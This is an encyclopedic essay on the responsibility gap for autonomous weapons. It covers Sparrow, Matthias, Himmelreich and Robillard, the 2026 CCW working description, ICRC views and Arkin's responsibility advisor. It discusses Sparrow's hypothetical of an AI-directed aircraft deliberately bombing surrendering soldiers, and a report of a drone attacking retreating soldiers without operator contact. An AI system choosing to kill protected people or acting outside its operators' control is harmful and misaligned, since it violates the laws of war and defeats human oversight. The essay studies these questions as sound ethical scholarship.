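# Responsibility for killings by autonomous weapons: the responsibility gap and the responsibility advisor

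## Autonomous weapons and the meanings of responsibility

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. When a soldier kills someone unlawfully, the soldier or the officer who gave the order can usually be held responsible. When an autonomous weapon does wrongful harm, there may be nobody who can justly be blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. They disagree about whether such gaps can occur and, if they can, whether they are a reason not to use the weapons. One engineering response is the responsibility advisor, a software component that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed to make human operators accept responsibility for what such a weapon does.

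The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the debate its standard example in *Killer Robots* (2007). An aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, made clear that they want to surrender, and pose no threat. There is no targeting error or confusion in the aircraft's orders, and the system has full knowledge of the situation and of what the bombs will do. Sparrow suggests possible reasons for the attack, such as the military burden of guarding prisoners or the fear that the deaths would spread among other troops, but none would justify it. A human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged with war crimes.

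Sparrow considers whether a court should try the programmers, the officer who ordered the aircraft into action or the machine itself, and argues that it would be unfair to blame any of them.

Sparrow's case is extreme because it requires a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and values and revises them through experience. He says that the "fire and forget" weapons of his day, which had only a limited ability to steer themselves or pursue a target, raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Diplomats have set a much lower threshold for calling a weapon autonomous.

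### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's group of governmental experts adopted a working description by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the description phrase by phrase. Anews reported in November 2026 that governments had still not settled whether any new rules would be legally binding.

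Engaging a target means applying force to it. Selecting one can be fairly simple. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, a human first activates the weapon. Sensor readings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature then trigger the strike when they match a "target profile", a generalized description of, for example, a type of military vehicle. Nothing in this process requires AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with certain loitering munitions (which wait over an area until a target appears) and the automatic guns that protect warships.

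The best-known of those guns is the Phalanx, a radar-guided system that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. According to the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates them, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because people decide beforehand what kind of object the system should attack and leave it to find particular objects of that kind. A weapon can still meet the definition with this human involvement. An earlier draft from the expert group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a system still qualifies when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

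The outer limit of the 2026 description is less clear. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that only assists a weapon. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser and could cover a network in which one sensor detects a candidate target, a second node validates it and a third fires, with the roles changing as circumstances change. This limit matters for blame as well as for treaty drafting, because a search for the responsible person has to start from some idea of who was operating what.

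A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition as long as a person chooses the target and decides to fire. This is true even if other functions are automated, such as navigation or locking on to a target that a human has already picked.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside this description. Sari's examples include Project Maven, a United States program that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery for human analysts, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. However much such systems influence a decision, a human still makes at least one decision between their output and any use of force. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that an earlier version of the UN description would not cover these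 tools.

Software that only makes recommendations can also raise a problem of responsibility. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows nearby objects as moving icons, each labeled friend or foe by an AI. The pilot makes the final decision, but very quickly and with little to go on except the labels. If a label is wrong, it is at least debatable whether the pilot is to blame for the deaths.

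### Senses of responsibility

People use the word "responsible" for several different things, and a good deal of confusion about autonomous weapons comes from running them together.

In the weakest sense, being responsible for a death means only having helped cause it. A corroded fuse that sets off a shell inside a gun is causally responsible for killing the crew, but nobody blames the fuse. Sparrow accepts that a robot can be causally responsible for deaths.

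An agent is morally responsible for an act or outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise the agent for it. For example, a guard who kills a prisoner out of spite is morally responsible for the killing. Sparrow ties this sense of responsibility closely to punishment and reward, which is one reason he doubts that a machine could ever be morally responsible.

A person who is accountable for an event must afterwards explain it to someone entitled to ask, and may face consequences. If an air strike kills villagers at a wedding, the commander who approved it must explain to an inquiry what the intelligence showed and who checked it, and may lose the command if the answers are poor. The commander has this obligation even if the inquiry finds that nobody was at fault.

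Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it may hold without moral blame. A state whose troops loot a town can owe compensation even if its government forbade looting and took every reasonable step to prevent it. Much of the legal discussion concerns accountability and liability more than blame. Christof Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, warned that autonomous weapons may be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". A new statute might resolve this objection without resolving the separate objection that nobody deserves blame.

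Responsibility can also mean the duties that come with a role. The officer of the watch on a warship is responsible for the ship's safety through the night, whether or not anything goes wrong. Neglecting such a duty is often grounds for blame. But an officer can do everything the role requires and still lose the ship, and the role alone does not make that officer blameworthy.

In the case of the surrendering soldiers, the aircraft caused the deaths. An inquiry could summon the officer who sent it, whose post included a duty to supervise its use, and the state that flew it could compensate the families. Even then, there might be no person who deserves blame for the killing. The responsibility gap is a gap in moral responsibility, so showing that someone is accountable or liable does not by itself close it.

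### The control and knowledge conditions

Arguments about whether a person deserves blame rely mainly on two conditions, control and knowledge. Under the control condition, a person is responsible only for what was sufficiently under their control. A sentry who falls asleep because an enemy agent drugged the coffee does not meet this condition. Under the knowledge condition, a person is responsible only for what they foresaw or should have foreseen. An artillery officer who shells a barn that enemy troops are using as an ammunition store may be innocent of the deaths of a family hiding inside, if no reasonable check would have revealed them. Not knowing about the family does not excuse an officer who skipped a reasonable check that would have revealed them.

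Both conditions can fail when software chooses the target. Sparrow holds that orders influence what an autonomous machine does without determining it, so the officer who issues them lacks control over the particular killing. If the system learns from its surroundings, its behavior may come to reflect that experience as much as its programmers' code, and Sparrow argues that the programmers cannot be held responsible for results "they could neither control nor predict". The ICRC has a related concern about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation.

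But control comes in degrees. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Such an operator keeps a meaningful share of control, at least while the communications link holds and there is time to react. Sparrow expects enemies to attack these links and combat to become too fast for humans to react.

The knowledge condition is hard to meet even with simple weapons. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. Circumstances may also change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily but returns to ordinary use before the weapon hits it. A commander who correctly classed the bus as a military target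 at launch would be wrong by the time of impact. A person's status can change faster, since a soldier can drop a rifle and surrender within seconds.

The commander may still be responsible, because the condition also covers what a person should have foreseen. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. It adds that they can do so only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. On this view, a commander who launches without such limits may be to blame for the launch, even without knowing which particular strike will follow. One of the main disputes is whether blame for the launch amounts to blame for the deaths.

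### The laws of war and rules of engagement

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, contain three rules that bear on every strike. Distinction, as the ICRC describes it, requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct their fire only at the latter. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a legitimate target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires people to take steps to ensure that an attack complies with the other two rules. In particular, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari points out that verification has to come before any judgment of proportionality, because the proportionality rule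 applies only to attacks on military objectives. The ICRC holds that all three rules presuppose human judgment about the specific context, and that people cannot hand this judgment over to a machine.

Combatants are normally lawful targets, but not once they have surrendered, which gives the soldiers in Sparrow's example a further protection. The laws of war also forbid giving "no quarter", that is, refusing to take prisoners. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are surrendering.

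Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and against whom its members may use force in a given mission, and they are often stricter than the laws of war. A peacekeeping patrol might have orders to fire only when someone fires on it, or only with approval from headquarters, even where the laws of war would permit an attack. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, as Sari describes it, reviewers check separately whether a proposed target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. A lawful strike can therefore still be against orders, though no order can make an unlawful attack lawful.

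### Firing, refusing, and Arkin's project

Software that applies such rules can make two kinds of error. It can fire when it should not, as Sparrow's aircraft does, or fail to fire when it should. Suppose enemy mortars are shelling a platoon from the yard of a building that the software has classed as a school. The software blocks the strike and soldiers in the platoon die, but the building had been empty for months. Their deaths raise the same question of who is responsible. If an operator instead forces the weapon to fire and the building turns out to be full of children, a human made the decision, but did so under pressure and perhaps with worse information than the software had.

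Arkin's group set out to address both directions. Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Lab at Georgia Tech, proposed the project to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000. He told *Communications of the ACM* that it "was a hard sell" and that the sum was far smaller than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. The group spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policy makers about their attitudes to lethal robots, and the second on design. It planned to build and test a proof of concept in the third. The lab's project page, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, describes the aim as "an artificial conscience" that would keep a robot within the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement.

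In Arkin's design, the ethical governor checks each proposed lethal action against coded constraints and permits or blocks it. The responsibility advisor informs the people around the weapon of their responsibilities, obtains their acceptance, explains refusals and reports overrides, whether the operator is stopping the weapon from firing or insisting that it fire. Arkin proposed the project a year before Sparrow's article appeared in print, so the project as a whole did not begin as a reply to that article. The advisor is the part that answers the objection that no one could be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the system. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said.

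## The argument that no one can justly be blamed

The philosophical discussion of responsibility gaps began with civilian machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, took most of his examples from ordinary life, including office elevators and a robot dog. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and users can lose so much control over it that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what it does. He thought society could not realistically give up learning machines and would have to find a way to deal with this gap. Three years later, Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons but concluded that armies should not deploy them.

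### How learning weakens control

According to Matthias, the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior and decide how to use it. By switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for the results. If a flaw makes the machine behave differently from what the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

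Sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself. It stores video images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no human command sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the bad decision depended on data the vehicle collected after it landed.

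Matthias worries that learning makes it routine for nobody to be responsible. The mere absence of a culprit cannot be his concern, since nobody is responsible in either version. The elevators in a tall office building, for example, may have to keep adjusting to changing traffic by trial and error, and some passengers will wait too long as a result. Even if engineers can prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, more careful programming would not remove the errors along the way, because they are part of how the system works.

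A programmer's control over software declines by degrees. A programmer who writes every instruction by hand can inspect the program, find the faulty line and correct it. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, the programmer may not know the order in which the software will apply the rules but can still read them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that, in Matthias's account, nobody can interpret directly, so its makers have to test it to infer what it has learned. If the network goes on learning in service, those tests go out of date. Matthias describes this loss of control as a change in the programmer's role from "coder" to "creator".

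### Sparrow's argument against deployment

Sparrow's argument has the following steps:

1. A weapon is permissible in a just war only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unjust to hold the designers of an autonomous weapon responsible for deaths that result from its own decisions.
3. It would be unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible for those deaths.
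4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible for them.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to deploy autonomous weapons in war.

The first step includes the word "normally" because Sparrow accepts that wars produce accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person. He bases the requirement that someone be responsible mainly on the respect that combatants owe their enemies. Some critics reject this requirement outright, but that dispute is separate from the question of who could be to blame.

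Sparrow treats the designers as responsible only if they were negligent. If they told the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, he argues, those who send it into battle take on the risk. More importantly, he thinks a weapon's learning breaks the connection between its designers and what it does. He compares the designers with parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

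Sparrow finds it harder to rule out the commanding officer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the decision to fire if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow grants that this comparison may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, and he says that existing weapons are still like artillery in this respect. But armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells do, so he thinks autonomy must be more than a tendency to go astray. He argues that if a weapon really chooses its targets, blaming the officer means blaming someone for another agent's choice. Himmelreich (2019), among others, replies that commanders have enough control to be responsible.

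Sparrow holds that the machine cannot be responsible because nobody could punish it. On his account, the weapon is independent enough to relieve the humans of responsibility but not developed enough to bear any itself. He uses child soldiers to show that this odd combination is possible. A child with a rifle makes real decisions that the adults who sent the child into battle do not control, yet the child does not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. This independence has little to do with reliability. Sparrow notes that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, and could still decide not to. He expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

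The comparison with child soldiers supports Sparrow less than he supposes. He says that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. But a commander who arms ten-year-olds and sends them into a village seems an obvious person to blame for what happens there. This reaction may come from the separate wrong of making children fight, which would not carry over to machines. Even so, the example does not clearly show that a subordinate's limited understanding relieves a superior of blame, and it might equally suggest that the superior should bear more.

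### Human approval for each shot

An army could try to avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force. When Sparrow asked about this in 2002, the manager of Future Combat Systems, a United States Army modernization program that relied heavily on robots, insisted that there would be such a requirement. Sparrow accepts that the requirement would work in the short to medium term.

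He doubts that it would last, partly because of the speed of combat and the vulnerability of communications links. He also sees a conflict in spending money to make weapons autonomous and then preventing them from acting autonomously. A weapon that has to wait for approval would also be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Once one state fields weapons without human oversight, the others will have a strong incentive to follow.

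Sparrow expected unsupervised operation to become normal, and the record since 2007 supports this prediction only in part. Some weapons, including the Phalanx gun, never needed approval for each shot. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems, cites a United Nations panel's report that a Kargu-2 drone in Libya may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers without a data link to its operator. However, the ICRC reports that almost all weapons now in use are supervised live. Live supervision is weaker than approval of each shot, but it means that unsupervised operation has not become normal.

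### Blaming the designers

Designers are plainly to blame in some cases, such as Oimann's example of an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians and so uses it as a tool for a crime. The hard cases are those in which a weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The number of such cases will depend on how much care designers are obliged to take.

Sparrow's own example suggests that the designers may bear more responsibility than he allows. In a note on the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, he explains that its "reasons" might be an observer's interpretation of a calculation that weighs factors its programmers selected. He thinks it quite possible that programmers would include objectives such as preserving friendly forces and attacking enemy morale. But a team that gave an aircraft those objectives, with no firm rule against attacking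 people who have surrendered, would have made an elementary mistake. They would not have intended the killings, but they should have foreseen something of the kind, which is enough to meet the knowledge condition. The example would clear the designers only if they had included such a rule and tested it properly, and the aircraft had still come to disregard it.

His point about disclosure also fails to show a gap. If a manufacturer discloses a weapon's limits, responsibility passes to the military, much as Matthias's operating manual passes it to an operator. Disclosure also may not clear the manufacturer completely. Suppose a company tells an army that its weapon mistakes one ambulance in ten for a troop carrier, and the army uses it near a hospital. The army is at fault, but the company knew what it was selling and how the buyer would use it. Sparrow acknowledges in another note that people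 can share responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions by assisting it or by shaping the circumstances in which it acts.

Swoboda (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, rejects the remaining claim, that learning breaks the connection between the designers and the result. Swoboda argues that the programmer still controls when and how the weapon learns from experience and can predict its "non-local behaviour", which seems to mean its general pattern of behavior rather than each particular decision. Swoboda considers this enough to make the programmer responsible.

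Designers can train a target recognition system, stop the learning, test the finished version and deliver only that. Matthias would say that some machines must keep adapting to work at all, and this may be true of the elevators in his example, but an army can decide to do without the extra performance. If designers let a weapon keep learning in combat with no limit on what it might learn, they made that decision and can be blamed for it. Sparrow's comparison with parents is misleading here, because parents cannot stop a child's learning and test the result before the child leaves home.

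However, a neural network is still hard to understand after its designers stop its learning. It may contain an error that no test revealed, so the designers have to rely on statistics. Matthias anticipated this reliance on statistics and rejected it. He thinks it is no answer to tell someone stuck on the 34th floor that 97 percent of elevators perform within 1 percent of the optimum, because the figure does not guarantee that a particular elevator will work.

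Matthias and Swoboda partly address different questions. A team that releases a weapon knowing that it misidentifies one target in fifty is responsible for accepting that rate. It is less clear that the team is to blame when the weapon misidentifies and kills a particular family. Swoboda argues that if autonomous weapons mistake protected people and objects for lawful targets less often than soldiers do, using them can be expected to save lives. In that case the team may have done nothing wrong by releasing the weapon, and the family's deaths might be nobody's fault even though everyone knew such deaths would occur.

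Some philosophers deny that an autonomous weapon makes any decisions of its own. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have already made. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that it is incoherent to suppose a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. In his view, an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a human institution in physical form. If the decision procedures of an office full of workers were written into software, he argues, the change would make no moral difference.

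Robillard spells out the consequences in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. If the weapon is not an agent, everyone who contributed to the harm is responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, like an unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights that people violate by reprogramming it or making it fight. Robillard adds that talk of a gap is dangerous because it gives designers and users an excuse not to ask whether they were at fault.

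His treatment of the weapon as an institution fits present systems well. It also explains why the people responsible can be hard to identify even when they exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to work out how much each had contributed, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, even an investigator who knew everything would find no one to blame.

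A commenter on Robillard's post objected that he had not ruled out a practical gap. When long chains of people train a weapon and set its rules, their connection to a particular death may be so weak that no fair procedure could divide the blame. That is a serious problem for a court or an inquiry, but it does not support Sparrow's claim that blaming anyone would be unjust in principle.

Robillard's choice between agent and institution is still too simple. He defines an agent as something that can respond to moral reasons, bear responsibility and have rights or interests. A child soldier has rights and makes decisions but is not fully responsible for those decisions, and nobody would conclude that they are really the recruiter's. Some decision makers therefore fall between agent and institution. For Sparrow, the example shows at most that a category between the two is coherent, and he has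 not shown that weapons will belong to it.

### Blaming the machine

If a weapon could itself be to blame for a killing, there would be no responsibility gap, whatever the designers and commanders had done. Sparrow denies that a weapon can be to blame because he links responsibility to punishment. He argues that it makes no sense to call something guilty if nobody could even imagine punishing it, though a criminal may escape punishment in practice.

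Sparrow considers how an army might punish a machine. If a sophisticated machine earned wages and had projects of its own, the army could dock its pay. It could also restrain the machine, send shocks through the sensors that detect damage, or destroy it. Sparrow thinks that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that matters to people. A victim's relative would not be satisfied to learn that the weapon had been unable to log on to the web to play chess. If the machine later turned out to be innocent, those who punished it would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, which was to avoid putting soldiers at risk.

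This makes responsibility depend heavily on a view about punishment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches the same conclusion about present machines from a weaker condition. People often deserve blame for things too minor to punish, but there is no point in blaming something that other people's reactions cannot affect, physically or mentally. The chapter treats the capacity to be affected as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since a dog can feel pain, yet nobody considers it morally responsible for knocking over a vase. Current machines lack this capacity. The chapter does not rule out that future machines might acquire it, and describes a thought experiment in which a scientist gradually replaces a person's nerve cells with microchips that do the same work.

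The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a machine could be responsible without being able to suffer. The essay starts from the premise that military robots will make mistakes, so useful ones will need some way to learn from human criticism. It proposes an internal state called "machine guilt". A robot with this state would represent that it had done something wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would cause it to reassess the actions open to it. The robot would feel no pain, and its moral abilities would extend only to its own work, just as an expert Go program is useless at chess.

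According to the essay, such a robot would deserve blame because blame could serve its usual purposes of marking the act as wrong and prompting the robot to acknowledge this and report that it was changing. Strictly speaking, nobody could punish a robot that cannot be harmed, but people could disable or destroy it in a way that expressed condemnation, which the essay calls "punishment*". Punishment* might deter other robots, reform the offender and communicate condemnation. If these are the good reasons for punishing human beings, they would apply to robots as well. If the only further reason for punishing human beings is a wish to see the wrongdoer hurt, the essay regards that as a reason to doubt human punishment.

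Sparrow partly concedes this view. He thinks punishment requires suffering if its purpose is to give offenders what they deserve or to deter crime, but he allows that it may not if the purpose is reform. A robot that reliably improved after criticism could meet a standard based only on reform.

But a robot can improve after criticism without deserving it. Its designers could correct the same fault by retraining it, and the essay concedes that they might build robots that revise their behavior without punishment, as soon as someone informs them of a wrong. At that point the procedure looks much like maintenance. The essay also criticizes the philosopher Stephen Kershnar for suggesting that an army could simply make whoever deploys the robot accountable. It replies that the question is whether anyone really deserves blame. A similar complaint applies to the essay's own proposal, because a sincere-sounding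 report from the software would not establish that the robot understood why killing the prisoners was wrong.

The essay weakens one part of Sparrow's case. He assumes that a responsible machine would also have the moral status of a soldier, so using it would save nobody from danger. Robillard likewise attaches rights or interests to genuine agency. But if moral understanding can exist without the capacity for suffering, a future robot could be responsible for its actions even though its destruction mattered little. No one has built such a robot, and the essay says that one is a long way off. Sparrow's premise about the machine therefore holds for present weapons and those likely to follow soon.

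### Two meanings of autonomy

Sparrow uses the word "autonomy" in more than one sense. When he describes the weapons, he emphasizes that they learn from experience and so become somewhat unpredictable. But he uses the word in a sense tied to agency when he explains why nobody else can be responsible for what they do. In this sense, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect ends that it has in some way chosen for itself. He also uses "choose" inconsistently. He lists the SLAM-ER cruise missile among existing weapons and says that it can choose a target when it reaches its area of operations, but he later distinguishes autonomous weapons from existing ones by their capacity to choose their own targets.

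If autonomy means only unpredictability, nobody would think of blaming the machine, but the case for excusing the humans is much weaker. Sparrow himself puts an officer who fires an unpredictable weapon in a position close to an artillery commander's. Matthias's argument uses only this sense of autonomy, and it depends on an important difference between a learning machine's errors and a stray shell, not on comparing the machine with a child. There may be such a difference, since gunners have a good idea of how far shells scatter, while a learning system may fail in a way nobody has seen before. But if the people fielding a weapon know that they cannot put limits on its errors, that is a reason to blame them for fielding it. That leaves cases in which everyone had good grounds for trusting the weapon and it failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Robillard would call these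 accidents, and Sparrow's first premise already allows for accidents as long as they are not typical of the weapon.

If autonomy means full agency, it is easier to see why the designers and the commander might not be to blame, since the machine made the decision to kill. But then it is hard to excuse the machine, because something that forms its own ends and acts on them for reasons looks like a proper target of blame. Sparrow himself says that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand".

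To avoid both problems, Sparrow needs a limited kind of agency, enough to make the killing the weapon's own act but too little to make the weapon responsible for it. His comparison with child soldiers is meant to provide an example. The argument is valid if he means this kind of agency throughout, but it then applies only to weapons that have it. Neither unpredictable behavior nor an ability to pick out targets, which mines and cruise missiles have in a simple form, would be evidence of such agency. Sparrow says that the difference between a weapon that merely might go astray and one that could choose to do so "must remain somewhat mysterious", but he relies on this difference to separate the weapons he objects to from those he accepts.

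Sparrow has since recognized the importance of the point in a related argument about whether autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. In *Robots and respect*, he writes that the strongest form of that argument depends on regarding the robot itself as doing the killing. If the robot is only a means for the people who send it to kill, he thinks the objection rests largely on convention.

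Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* tries to remove the ambiguity with a distinction from the political theorist Heather Roff. Autonomy can mean governing oneself or having a power to act that someone else has delegated. Schieman holds that foreseeable weapons will be autonomous only in the delegated sense, so responsibility stays with the people who delegate. He also objects that, by Sparrow's strict definition, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and not simply for their own. Sparrow could answer that a soldier who murders prisoners out of spite is pursuing a private end. But commanders can still share the blame for such murders, for example if they knew the soldier was dangerous and kept him at his post.

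The weapons that diplomats are now discussing need not have the kind of agency Sparrow describes. Even a radar-guided gun with fixed rules can meet the expert group's working description. Himmelreich likewise assumes only that autonomous weapons decide in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when the light is about to turn red. To excuse the officer in such cases, Sparrow would have to show that the officer had too little control over what the weapon did, since he cannot point to a choice that the machine made for itself.

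## Whether commanders control the weapons they send

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon decides whether to launch it, and usually where and for how long it will operate, but not which particular objects it will strike. Sparrow holds that this is too little control to make the commander responsible for a wrongful killing. Himmelreich replies that a commander can control the risk of such a killing without controlling the killing itself, and that this is enough for responsibility.

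### Control over a risk

Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where a machine does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The machine must be a minimal kind of agent that can form something like beliefs and act on them but cannot bear responsibility. This excludes floods and landslides, for which nobody is responsible either.

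Himmelreich reconstructs the argument for a gap as an argument by elimination, like Sparrow's. It rules out the commander because responsibility requires control and the weapon selected the targets. Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that a gap would be a problem, but he disputes the claim that the commander lacked control.

Under his fairly demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about and the outcome would not occur without that order. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, not just the actual one. Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. The weapon will bomb the compound if, and only if, it receives the order, so the commander controls the bombing even though a machine carries it out.

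Himmelreich then considers a different order, in which the commander tells the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and has no contact with it afterwards. The weapon finds a target and bombs it. The commander does not control this bombing, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led the weapon to another target or to none. But the commander does control whether the weapon is in the region, and so whether anyone there is at risk from it. Himmelreich calls the bombing of this target a "particular outcome". He calls the wider outcome, in which the weapon goes out and bombs some target or none, a "probabilistic outcome".

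The wider outcome has to include the launch. Even a weapon that never left its hangar would fit the description "bombs some target or none", so no order could affect whether that description is true. The commander controls the launch and, with it, the range of results that it makes possible.

Himmelreich uses two examples to show that this is enough for responsibility. In the first, a killer has two captives and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but is obviously responsible for the death. The second example addresses the objection that the killer is responsible only because he meant harm. The head of a mountain rescue team orders rangers to attempt a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted everyone to survive and may not deserve blame, but still has to answer for deciding to take the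 risk.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting the control requirement. It gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. The chapter argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in the same position.

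### Responsibility for the risk or for the deaths

One can object that control over the launch is not control over the particular killing. Himmelreich agrees, and sets out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control the particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Some use a weaker notion of control, under which the commander does control the bombing. Others accept moral luck, the view that people can be responsible for outcomes they don't control. Still others hold that responsibility for an outcome can come from an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Himmelreich himself gives up the third claim. He thinks the commander is clearly responsible, but that it is much less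 clear whether the commander is responsible for the bombing rather than for the risk.

This is a problem for him because, by his own definition, there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what the machine did. If the machine bombed soldiers who were surrendering, and the commander is responsible only for the risk that it would do something like that, the gap seems to remain. His best answer is the case of the two captives. Strictly speaking, the killer controlled only the fact that one of them would die, but nobody would say that no one is to blame for the first captive's death.

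Himmelreich's argument is convincing for reckless commanders but less so for careful ones. If an officer should not have launched the weapon, the victims' families can blame the officer for exposing the victims to exactly the harm that followed. Himmelreich counts people as responsible if they must explain what they did and perhaps apologize, even when blame would be unfair. That is closer to accountability than to the kind of moral responsibility at issue in a responsibility gap. His argument shows that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon always has something to answer for, and it allows for blame when the risk was unreasonable. If the risk was reasonable and the soldiers died anyway, perhaps nobody deserves blame for their deaths. But the same is true of a careful artillery strike that goes wrong, so the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons.

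Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who could have avoided the risk by not deploying the weapon. Commanders in war often don't have that option. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, points out that refusing to use AI may also leave a commander with "dirty hands" if the AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. A commander who must choose between an autonomous weapon and an artillery barrage controls only which risk the civilians face. The commander still has to justify the choice, and anyone judging it has to consider what the barrage would probably have done.

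### An example with forty engagements

The risk depends heavily on how the commander sets up the mission. In an invented example, a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a valley for several days to attack military vehicles. It will carry out 40 engagements, each with a 1 percent chance of a wrongful strike, for example on a tractor pulling a trailer full of farm workers. An error in one engagement does not change the chance of an error in another.

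The chance that all 40 engagements go well is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 0.67, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 33 percent. An army that ran five such missions should expect about two wrongful strikes.

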